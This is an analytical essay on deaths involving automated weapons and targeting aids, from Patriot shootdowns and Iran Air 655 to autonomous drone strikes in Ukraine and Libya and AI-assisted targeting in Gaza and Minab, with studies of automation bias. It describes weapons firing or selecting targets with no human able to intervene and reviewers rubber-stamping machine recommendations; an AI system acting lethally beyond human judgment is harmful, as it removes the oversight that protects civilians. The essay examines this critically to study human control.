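The transponder had passed a check before take-off, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The inquiry found that the most likely explanation was a power failure, which the cockpit might not have indicated. An encrypted reply would have prevented the classification. The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, so it could not query the aircraft that way. Loading them might not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power.

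The computer had therefore classified the track, but people launched the missile, and the inquiry says they had about one minute to decide. Their check added little because the missing IFF reply had already contributed to the computer's hostile classification, so the crew were counting the same failure again. Independent evidence would have had to come from outside the battery, but its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit.

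The crew could also have tested the classification by waiting. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The inquiry calls this crew fully trained, but says the training covered generic threats and not how to recognise false alarms. Humans approved the firing, but they relied almost entirely on the computer's classification.

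### The American F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any battery fired. Hawley explains that they left the batteries' computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready.

In early April, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know or forgot that the computers were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

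The missile used its own seeker for the last part of its flight. With no ballistic missile there, the seeker locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly (The Register, 2004).

No one decided to fire at White's aircraft or at anything else. The computer reported a target, the launcher fired automatically, and the seeker selected a different object from the one reported. People had chosen the automatic mode and given the order that released the launcher, but nobody assessed the engagement before it began. The shooting down of the F/A-18 is therefore a clearer case of a machine acting without human judgment than that of the Tornado.

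An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because he thought the board had concluded only with hindsight that the evidence available at the time justified aborting. He doubted that the crew knew what they had hit. The commanders' safeguard was also partly to blame, since under it an order that sounds like preparation served as permission to fire.

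### Whether more supervision would have helped

The Defense Science Board blamed poor identification friend or foe (IFF), Patriot's largely automatic operation, and weak links between air defence systems. It recommended giving operators more control. It also called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. All nine engagements of ballistic missiles succeeded or probably succeeded, and none of those missiles hurt anyone in the coalition.

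Hawley supports better oversight but doubts that people can provide it reliably. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that his 1992 paper on the risks of automating air defence had predicted everything that happened. Between the paper and those events, the Army had staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and given them less training. Much of that training was rote drills, which prepare an operator for the expected sequence of events but not for a false track.

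Operators would still struggle to stay alert after a better training course. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep them alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". This is harder because an operator may watch thousands of harmless tracks before a false alarm appears, and each uneventful shift strengthens the belief that the system is right. Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

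Two other sources support Hawley's account, which matters because he may have been inclined to see his own warning confirmed. The British inquiry listed training and firing doctrine among the factors that contributed to the Tornado's loss, and the Defense Science Board reported that operators had learned to trust the software.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, went further and barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft but gave up much of the defence against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before such permission could. Patriot did not fire again in that war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

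By 2017, the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and was teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported that the courses were not much longer, that soldiers still moved to other jobs before mastering this one, and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Many people at first suspected that the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, had misclassified the Airbus as a fighter.

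The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. Admiral William Crowe, then the country's highest-ranking officer, noted in his review that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, which was "still a matter for human judgment".

The airliner was transmitting an ordinary civilian IFF signal, but a sailor also picked up a military signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and wrongly announced an F-14. The military signal may have come from another aircraft. The sailor had pointed the IFF equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport from which the airliner had taken off, and the equipment did not follow a moving target unless someone adjusted it by hand.

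The second error concerned altitude. The ship's data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but in the last half minute before the captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that it was descending. Three others believed this too, perhaps because they had heard the report. An officer had suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but no one else challenged the F-14 label. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* notes that another American ship, USS Sides, identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

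Crowe did not think these errors decided the outcome. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, the aircraft was heading towards it without answering radio warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes. Without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe believed the captain would have treated it the same way. His defence of the captain should be read with some caution, because the Pentagon was judging its own officers and Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran. But if he was right about the label, the more serious fault was treating an unidentified aircraft as hostile until someone proved otherwise. Patriot's criteria treated a missing IFF reply similarly.

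The shooting down of Iran Air 655 was a human error made under pressure, not an act without human judgment, because a captain considered this particular aircraft and ordered the attack. The design of the equipment also contributed. Crowe recommended that the ship's large displays make vital information easier to pick out, and that the Navy consider showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

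### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Aegis was also involved when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. This time the identification equipment was faulty. The jets were returning to their carrier after an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, and the Gettysburg's crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first jet's crew ejected before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

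The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly and that the sailors on duty did not know it was down. The link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had also suffered outages. A Navy official said a software problem affected IFF across the fleet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the ship had marked the jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that investigators partly blamed a false belief that both systems were working.

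*Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. But they mostly blamed the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything the crew could have known. The Navy's own summary, in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists poor joint training, backup and cohesion, and mentions no technical fault.

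The failure of automatic identification therefore contributed to a human decision. The attack was much harder to stop once it had begun. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, and someone radioed "Stop shooting at us". According to Air Force Times, the watch officer responsible did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007, a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa. Early reports made it sound like a robot out of control. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, and Democracy Now! ran the headline *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007).

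In the official account, the gun fired far fewer than hundreds of shells. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reports the defence minister telling parliament that technicians had just repaired the gun, one of eight standing 20 metres apart in a line, and that the fatal burst lasted an eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives the minister's account as eight shells in two seconds, after the gun had swung 90 degrees to the left.

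A military board of inquiry and the police blamed a mechanical failure and ruled out both software and human negligence. A connection between a hand-operated lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. A similar weapon in another country had suffered a pin failure, which the manufacturer had not reported to South Africa. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disputed the finding on negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the stops meant to keep the gun from turning too far were apparently missing.

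Young disputes who should have prevented the accident, but doesn't suggest that a computer selected the soldiers as a target. Army Technology reported that an inspection found broken spring pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type, which gives the official finding some physical support. Unless new evidence points to the software, these nine deaths should not be counted as harm from machine decisions.

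## Weapons that choose a target with no operator able to intervene

Nobody can call back a drone that carries a camera and a computer but no radio, whereas an operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, even one that the system fired automatically. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone, apparently one without a radio, killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian examiners say that image-recognition software picked its final target, which would mean that it used machine learning, unlike the Patriot. Two earlier claims that such weapons have killed people, one from Ukraine and one from Libya, rest on weaker evidence.

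### What counts as selecting a target

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a general description of a target, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) calls this description a "target profile". In an earlier position paper, the ICRC (2021) distinguished autonomous weapons from others by whether a person chooses the specific target.

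The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has chosen. An officer could use either kind to destroy a fuel truck. She can program a drone to fly to a crossroads and explode there, and it will strike that place even if the truck has left. Or she can find the truck through the drone's camera, mark it on her screen and let software steer the final approach, following the truck if it moves.

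Or she can outline an area on a map and order the drone to attack any fuel truck inside it, and the software selects the truck. How much she leaves to the software depends on how many objects could match. If she has just seen a single truck in a small field, outlining the field amounts to choosing the truck. If the area is a town and the drone searches it for an hour, she cannot know what it will hit.

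### Why jamming favours weapons without a link

A remotely piloted drone usually sends video to its pilot by radio and receives commands in return. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the noise reaching the drone, relative to the pilot's signal, is roughly

noise / signal = (*P*(jammer) / *P*(pilot)) × (*d*(pilot) / *d*(jammer))²

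where *P* is the power of each transmitter and *d* its distance from the drone. If the two transmitters are equally powerful, the pilot is 10 kilometres away and the jammer is 500 metres away, the noise is 400 times stronger than the signal. Terrain and equipment change the figures, but a jammer near the target has the most effect as the drone arrives, which is when a pilot would choose what to hit.

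Armies have several ways to keep drones working without a radio link. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control but ties the drone to the cable. Others fly to programmed coordinates and miss anything that has moved. If the pilot marks a target from far enough away, software can finish the attack after the link fails. Software that selects the target itself needs no link at any stage, but without one a supervisor cannot stop a wrong act, however much time is available.

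Armies have reasons besides jamming to want weapons that work without an operator. Pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, and the ICRC notes that armies could field more unmanned weapons with fewer people if nobody had to direct each strike. CSIS, an American think tank, estimates in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. That figure supports relying less on a pilot's constant control, but it does not show that software is better at choosing targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, said in an article stored in the AI Incident Database that his government was trying to stimulate "every stage of autonomy".

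### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), published in The New York Times, is the main account of the strike. The drone resembled a model aeroplane. According to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the newspaper's findings, it was a Molniya and flew in a group of about six.

Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the station. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student who had tried to run away.

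Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Local air defence officials told Kramer the tests had targeted military recruitment centres, as well as pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. It is unclear why Russia would target petrol stations in these tests.

### What the wreckage can prove

The drones in the Ukrainian case carried cameras but no antennas, and none in the group was transmitting. This is strong evidence that no operator could intervene, but much weaker evidence that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly to programmed coordinates without an antenna.

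Investigators also found small computers made by the American company Nvidia, which can run image-recognition software. But Russia has put the same model into other weapons, including a cruise missile, so finding one in a drone does not show what it was doing there. The computer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say it held images of the terrain. These would have helped the drone follow landmarks, possibly to a target that a person had picked.

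The code is the only evidence that bears directly on target selection. Officials say it showed which kinds of objects the drone would recognise and attack, including propane tanks, but the public knows the code only from their description. Even an accurate description would show only what the software could select, not what it matched in the last seconds of this flight. This is presumably why Kramer's sources call the tanks only the "most likely" target.

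Only the hardware has been independently confirmed. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia identified its product from the pictures. The company said it does not sell the computer in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. Kramer reports that a forensic team examined wreckage from the deadly strike, but Meduza points out that this wreckage does not appear in the article.

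Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless. But its officials could have condemned an attack on a petrol station without inventing an AI system. Fedorov, by then defence minister, also acknowledged to The New York Times that Ukraine was testing its own drones in Crimea that select targets independently. There are no known deaths from those tests.

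Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She described the Nvidia computer as "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, which is a weaker claim than saying it proves what happened on 6 July. The Ukrainian account is probably right, but it would be much stronger if outside experts could examine the code.

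### Which error killed

The software does not seem to have misidentified anything. As far as the evidence shows, the drone was heading for the kind of object its developers had trained it to attack. Its navigation failed, which determined where it exploded and therefore probably who died.

However, better navigation might not have saved lives. A drone that got around the building would have struck propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, and the explosion could have been larger. Using fixed coordinates at the same station instead of the software would have been about as dangerous. Not attacking the station would most clearly have spared these three people, and the main cause of their deaths was the human decision to attack it.

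A radio link would have given a pilot one more chance to prevent them. A pilot watching the video might have steered around the building, or seen people and turned away. But the pilot would have been attacking the same petrol station under the same orders, so it is far from certain that having one would have helped.

One could dispute whether the drone selected its target. The chair of the UN expert group treats naming a particular enemy formation as choosing the target, and naming a particular petrol station looks similar. The software chose only among the objects at the station. Still, nobody looked at the scene before the final approach, and the operators could not have known who would be standing nearby. The human decision to attack the station nevertheless accounts for most of the harm.

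### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut roughly two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", searching an area and attacking whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all", not even video.

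Afterwards, people flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two dead soldiers, with the caveat "if true".

If the account is accurate, this was a clearer case of a machine selecting targets than Zaporizhzhia, because people chose only an area. But nobody saw the attack. The observers inferred from what they found later that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers, but shells, mines or piloted drones could also have killed soldiers near Bakhmut. Even if each target took a separate drone, the account doesn't explain what happened to the other seven of the ten drones.

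Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. He is developing a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step, and he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. But he was describing the kind of attack the ban forbids, and a company inventing a success might have claimed a bigger one than two soldiers and a truck.

A Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). This does not contradict Kokhanovskyy, who described a single test. One academic whom New Scientist consulted concluded that the test must have shown humans to be more effective, since Ukraine did not repeat it. That is possible, but legal doubts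 or the danger of hitting Ukrainian troops would explain the decision not to repeat it equally well.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described an offensive that began in March 2020, in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli pushed back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel reported that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops, and that these weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. It also reported that jamming had disabled the small drones on Haftar's side in the same battle.

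The panel did not say this was the first killing by an autonomous weapon, although many news outlets reported it that way. Because the panel wrote "or", its sentence does not establish which weapon hit which convoy, and a weapon that can attack without a link to its operator may still have used one. The annex on the Kargu-2 is an infographic about the drone and contains no account of an attack.

The panel's phrase "suffered significant casualties" appears to describe losses of Pantsir air defence systems, which are the subject of the sentence before it. A Verge article, which Rešlová reprints for law students in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, instead used the phrase to report that Haftar's forces had suffered casualties from autonomous weapons.

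Experts in the same article disagreed about whether the Kargu-2 had operated autonomously. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel had strongly implied that it had. Jack McDonald of King's College London said it could operate autonomously but nobody knew whether it had. The fighting also involved howitzers and rockets, which makes it harder to attribute any death to one weapon.

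Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that the Kargu-2 had flown to target areas by itself in Libya, but that operators had decided on each strike (*Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'*, 2021). The manufacturer also denied autonomous attacks (Shephard Media, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, 2021). İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the Turkish forces' procedure for giving the final order ruled out such attacks, though he conceded that they were technically possible (TurDef, *Demir Denies UN Report*). All three had reasons to deny autonomous attacks, but the panel published no evidence that refuted them.

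### How strong the three claims are

| | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Libya, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from this weapon | Three named civilians | Probably two soldiers, inferred afterwards | None confirmed |
| No operator could intervene | Very likely, from the wreckage and radio silence | Only the developer's word | Unknown, and Turkish sources deny it |
| Software chose the target | Likely within the petrol station, from officials' description of the code | Only the developer's word | Possible, but unconfirmed |
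| Overall evidence | Fairly strong | Weak to moderate | Weak |

The strongest evidence therefore concerns a strike in which people had already picked the petrol station. The Bakhmut test would be a clearer example of a machine choosing its victims, but the evidence for it is one man's account.

Better evidence will be hard to get, because a drone without a data link sends back no video of what it selected. Bystanders cannot tell whether a drone chose its own target, because a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously "will look exactly like" one under manual control, as Kallenborn put it. The ICRC warned in 2021 that many remotely controlled weapons needed only a software upgrade, or a change in how armies used them, to attack by themselves. Earlier unreported cases are therefore quite possible.

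### The comparison with landmines

Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, wrote that experts believed the drone's three victims were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. That is hard to accept because landmines also kill with no operator able to intervene. Like a protection relay, a typical anti-personnel mine follows a fixed rule, exploding when the weight on it exceeds a limit. The soldier who buries it chooses the place and the type of trigger, but doesn't see who steps on it and cannot stop the explosion.

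Mines killed people without human judgment many decades before AI, and the ICRC classes them as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Like other autonomous weapons, they can be used to close off an area without soldiers to guard it.

Mines have killed so many civilians that most countries have banned the anti-personnel kind, so comparing the new weapons to mines is a poor reason for complacency. Target recognition also changes where a weapon can strike, what it can distinguish, and how predictable its mistakes are.

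A mine stays where someone put it, so people can fence it off or learn to avoid the area. A drone searches for its target and can reach people who had no reason to expect danger. But a mine stays dangerous for longer and can kill a farmer decades after a war, while a small drone soon runs out of power.

A mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child of the same weight, but recognition software might. Kramer reports that some experts would therefore require future weapons to have AI, since ordinary bombs and shells do not check what they will hit. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the software being reliable and its users wanting to spare civilians. In Zaporizhzhia, recognition software was apparently used to find propane tanks at a petrol station. The drones near Bakhmut were set to attack everything they detected, so, like mines, they did not distinguish between soldiers and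 civilians.

Anyone who knows a mine's trigger can predict what will set it off. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dives at radar transmissions. It is nearly as predictable as a mine, even though it moves. Kallenborn remarked that a child walking down the street will not have a powerful radar in a backpack, so the Harpy would have no reason to target the child. A weapon that relies on image recognition could mistake the same child for a soldier, and nobody can list in advance all the images that would fool it.

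The ICRC and supporters of these weapons also disagree about precision, partly because they define it differently. Software may steer a drone into a truck more accurately than a pilot can, but the ICRC argues that autonomous weapons make attacks less precise because the user knows less about which truck the drone will hit, and when and where.

The base rate matters here as it did for Patriot's alarms, but here the person who chooses the search area largely determines what share of the vehicles are military. Suppose a drone attacks the first vehicle its software classifies as a military truck, and the software recognises 95 per cent of military trucks but misclassifies 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as military trucks. The drone would hit a civilian vehicle slightly more than half the time in a district with 5 military trucks and 500 civilian vehicles, but about 1 per cent of the time on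 a stretch of front with 5 of each.

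## Human approval given without human judgment

Armies often require a person to approve each target that a computer suggests, but that person may lack the time or information needed to reject it. Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds checking each suspected militant whom a computer system had marked in Gaza. In February 2026 an American strike killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran. According to press reports, targeting software had recommended the site. People apparently gave the final approval in both cases, and the dispute is over whether they judged the targets themselves or only approved the computer's suggestions.

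### What a real judgment requires

An approver needs enough time to understand each case. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a column of tanks is still on the same road as an hour ago, but not to establish that a particular man belongs to an armed group.

The reviewer also needs information that is independent of the machine's recommendation. If software recommends 100 targets and 10 are wrong, a reviewer with her own evidence might approve 95 per cent of the correct targets and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. She would approve about 86 correct targets and 2 wrong ones, reducing the share of wrong targets from 10 per cent to about 2. A reviewer who only rereads the record that the software used will be relying on the same mistaken information, however long she takes. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, but no evidence from outside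 the battery.

The person who approves a target must have the authority to refuse, and her refusal must stop the attack. The consequences for her of refusing must not be so severe that she would approve the target anyway.

Finally, she should sometimes refuse. Actual refusals are evidence that the other conditions hold, and outsiders could check them if armies published the numbers. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong and *r* the share that reviewers reject. Even if every rejection is correct, the share of wrong targets among those approved is at least

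(*e* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

If 10 per cent of recommended targets are wrong and reviewers reject 1 per cent of them, at least 9.1 per cent of the approved targets are wrong, so the review achieves very little. A low rejection rate is harmless if the software is almost never wrong. But a high rejection rate does not by itself show that the review works, because a reviewer who rejects one target in ten at random leaves the share of errors unchanged on average.

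A commander need not meet these conditions personally, as long as somebody in the chain has assessed the target. Generals have always approved attacks on the word of analysts they never met. If an analyst studied a building for a week, a person has judged it, even if the general signs the order in seconds. The danger is that everyone in the chain assumes that someone else, or the software, has checked the target.

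### Experiments on automation bias

A person with time, independent information and authority may still not use them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), an experiment with 80 students on a simulated flight. The students had to keep the aircraft on course while watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that signalled when a gauge needed a response. The students had learned beforehand that the aid was usually right and the gauges were always right.

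When the aid failed to announce an event, students who relied on it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, while students without an aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although their gauges contradicted it.

The students lacked pilots' training and no lives were at risk in the simulation, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found in 1998 that experienced airline pilots made both kinds of error too. In a later experiment, students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors than the others.

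Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a military task on a much larger sample in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, they could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system and then change their answer. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not test training.

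In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed participants a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then had to classify one of the images from memory and decide whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, so they had no good reason to trust it. When it disagreed, most participants reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, the same as guessing.

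None of these experiments tested trained targeting staff working with real intelligence, so the percentages do not apply to a military headquarters. Holbrook's participants were also unsure of what they had seen, and it is reasonable to change an uncertain answer after a second opinion if the advice is informed. Targeting staff are often in the same position, since they see a recommendation but not how reliable it is in that case.

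### Lavender

Abraham based his account on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. He described Lavender as a machine-learning system that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. Fortune (2024), summarising the investigation, noted that the data behind the system also included some civil defence workers, which could have led it to mark other people like them.

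The officers said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One of the officers, quoted by Longreads (2024), said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that they spent the 20 seconds making sure the target was male.

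If the sample's error rate had held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people (10 per cent of 37,000). Checking all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours, or about a working week for five officers.

These figures only show what the report would imply. The list changed over time, and the error rate may have changed with it. The 3,700 is also not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and because bombs aimed at one person often killed others nearby.

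On this account, the approval fails at least two of the conditions. Twenty seconds was too short, and the officers routinely checked only that the target was male. That check could not show that a man was a civil defence worker or had the same name as a militant. Nobody has published how often the officers refused.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts" and said analysts have orders to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own restrictions. In its response to The Guardian, which had also reported the officers' claims, the military added that it directs strikes only at military targets and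 follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

The same response described Lavender as "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to produce current information on members of armed groups. It was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024). If analysts used it this way, they may well have met the conditions for real judgment, because an entry would only have started an inquiry and someone would have looked for other evidence before approving an attack.

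In both accounts, a computer compiled intelligence about individuals, and people approved the strikes. The accounts differ on whether an entry in the database was enough to approve a strike. Both could be true if officers skipped the required checks in the first weeks of the war, because the military mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did.

Outside evidence partly supports the officers' account. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The officers also described conduct that reflected badly on themselves, so they are less likely to have invented it. But Fortune could not verify what they said, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully test such claims unless the military opens its systems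 to outsiders. Six people's accounts also cannot establish how other officers handled thousands of names. The military could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many of Lavender's entries its analysts rejected.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In July, 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

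Reported death tolls for the Minab school airstrike range from 156 to at least 175, and most of the dead were children in every count that reports the number of children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths in March. Iran's authorities put the number at 168, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), and the judiciary's news agency counted 66 boys and 54 girls among the dead. The UN mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gave 156 deaths, including 120 children.

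The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that was once part of the base. Air Force Times cites satellite images showing that a wall went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, adds that the images showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings years before the attack.

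American military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but their observations never reached the main database used for targeting. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, says investigators found two central failures: others missed a note by one analyst, and computer systems did not exchange information.

### What Maven contributed

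The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, a programme for analysing images. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data into a single view of the battlefield. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said the system also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

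The most detailed account of Maven's role at Minab comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which EconoTimes summarises. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that the site was among Maven's recommended targets for the first day of the war. They also said that some staff at U.S. Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had trusted such recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he was giving his own assessment.

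No published finding shows that an algorithm chose the school. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Dario Amodei did not know what role his company's AI model Claude, which was part of Maven, had played in the strike.

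The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March, and by July members of Congress were demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

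Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people, and the outdated record supports them. The same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA mistook the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. The agency's director, George Tenet, told Congress that its databases listed the embassy at an old address, and that an officer's doubts about the target had not stopped the attack.

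The software may still have made the error harder to catch. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut the work of drawing up target lists from hours to minutes. People had presumably spent some of those hours looking at the sites. A recommendation from a system that combines many sources can also look like fresh confirmation, even if it rests on a single old entry.

It is unknown how long anyone spent reviewing the school as a target. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Each review could have taken longer than that, because many people could work at the same time and could have started before the war. Fifty reviewers working 12 hours each would have had 36 minutes per target, and five would have had less than four minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time for such reviews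 is "exceedingly small", but he was speaking about these systems in general.

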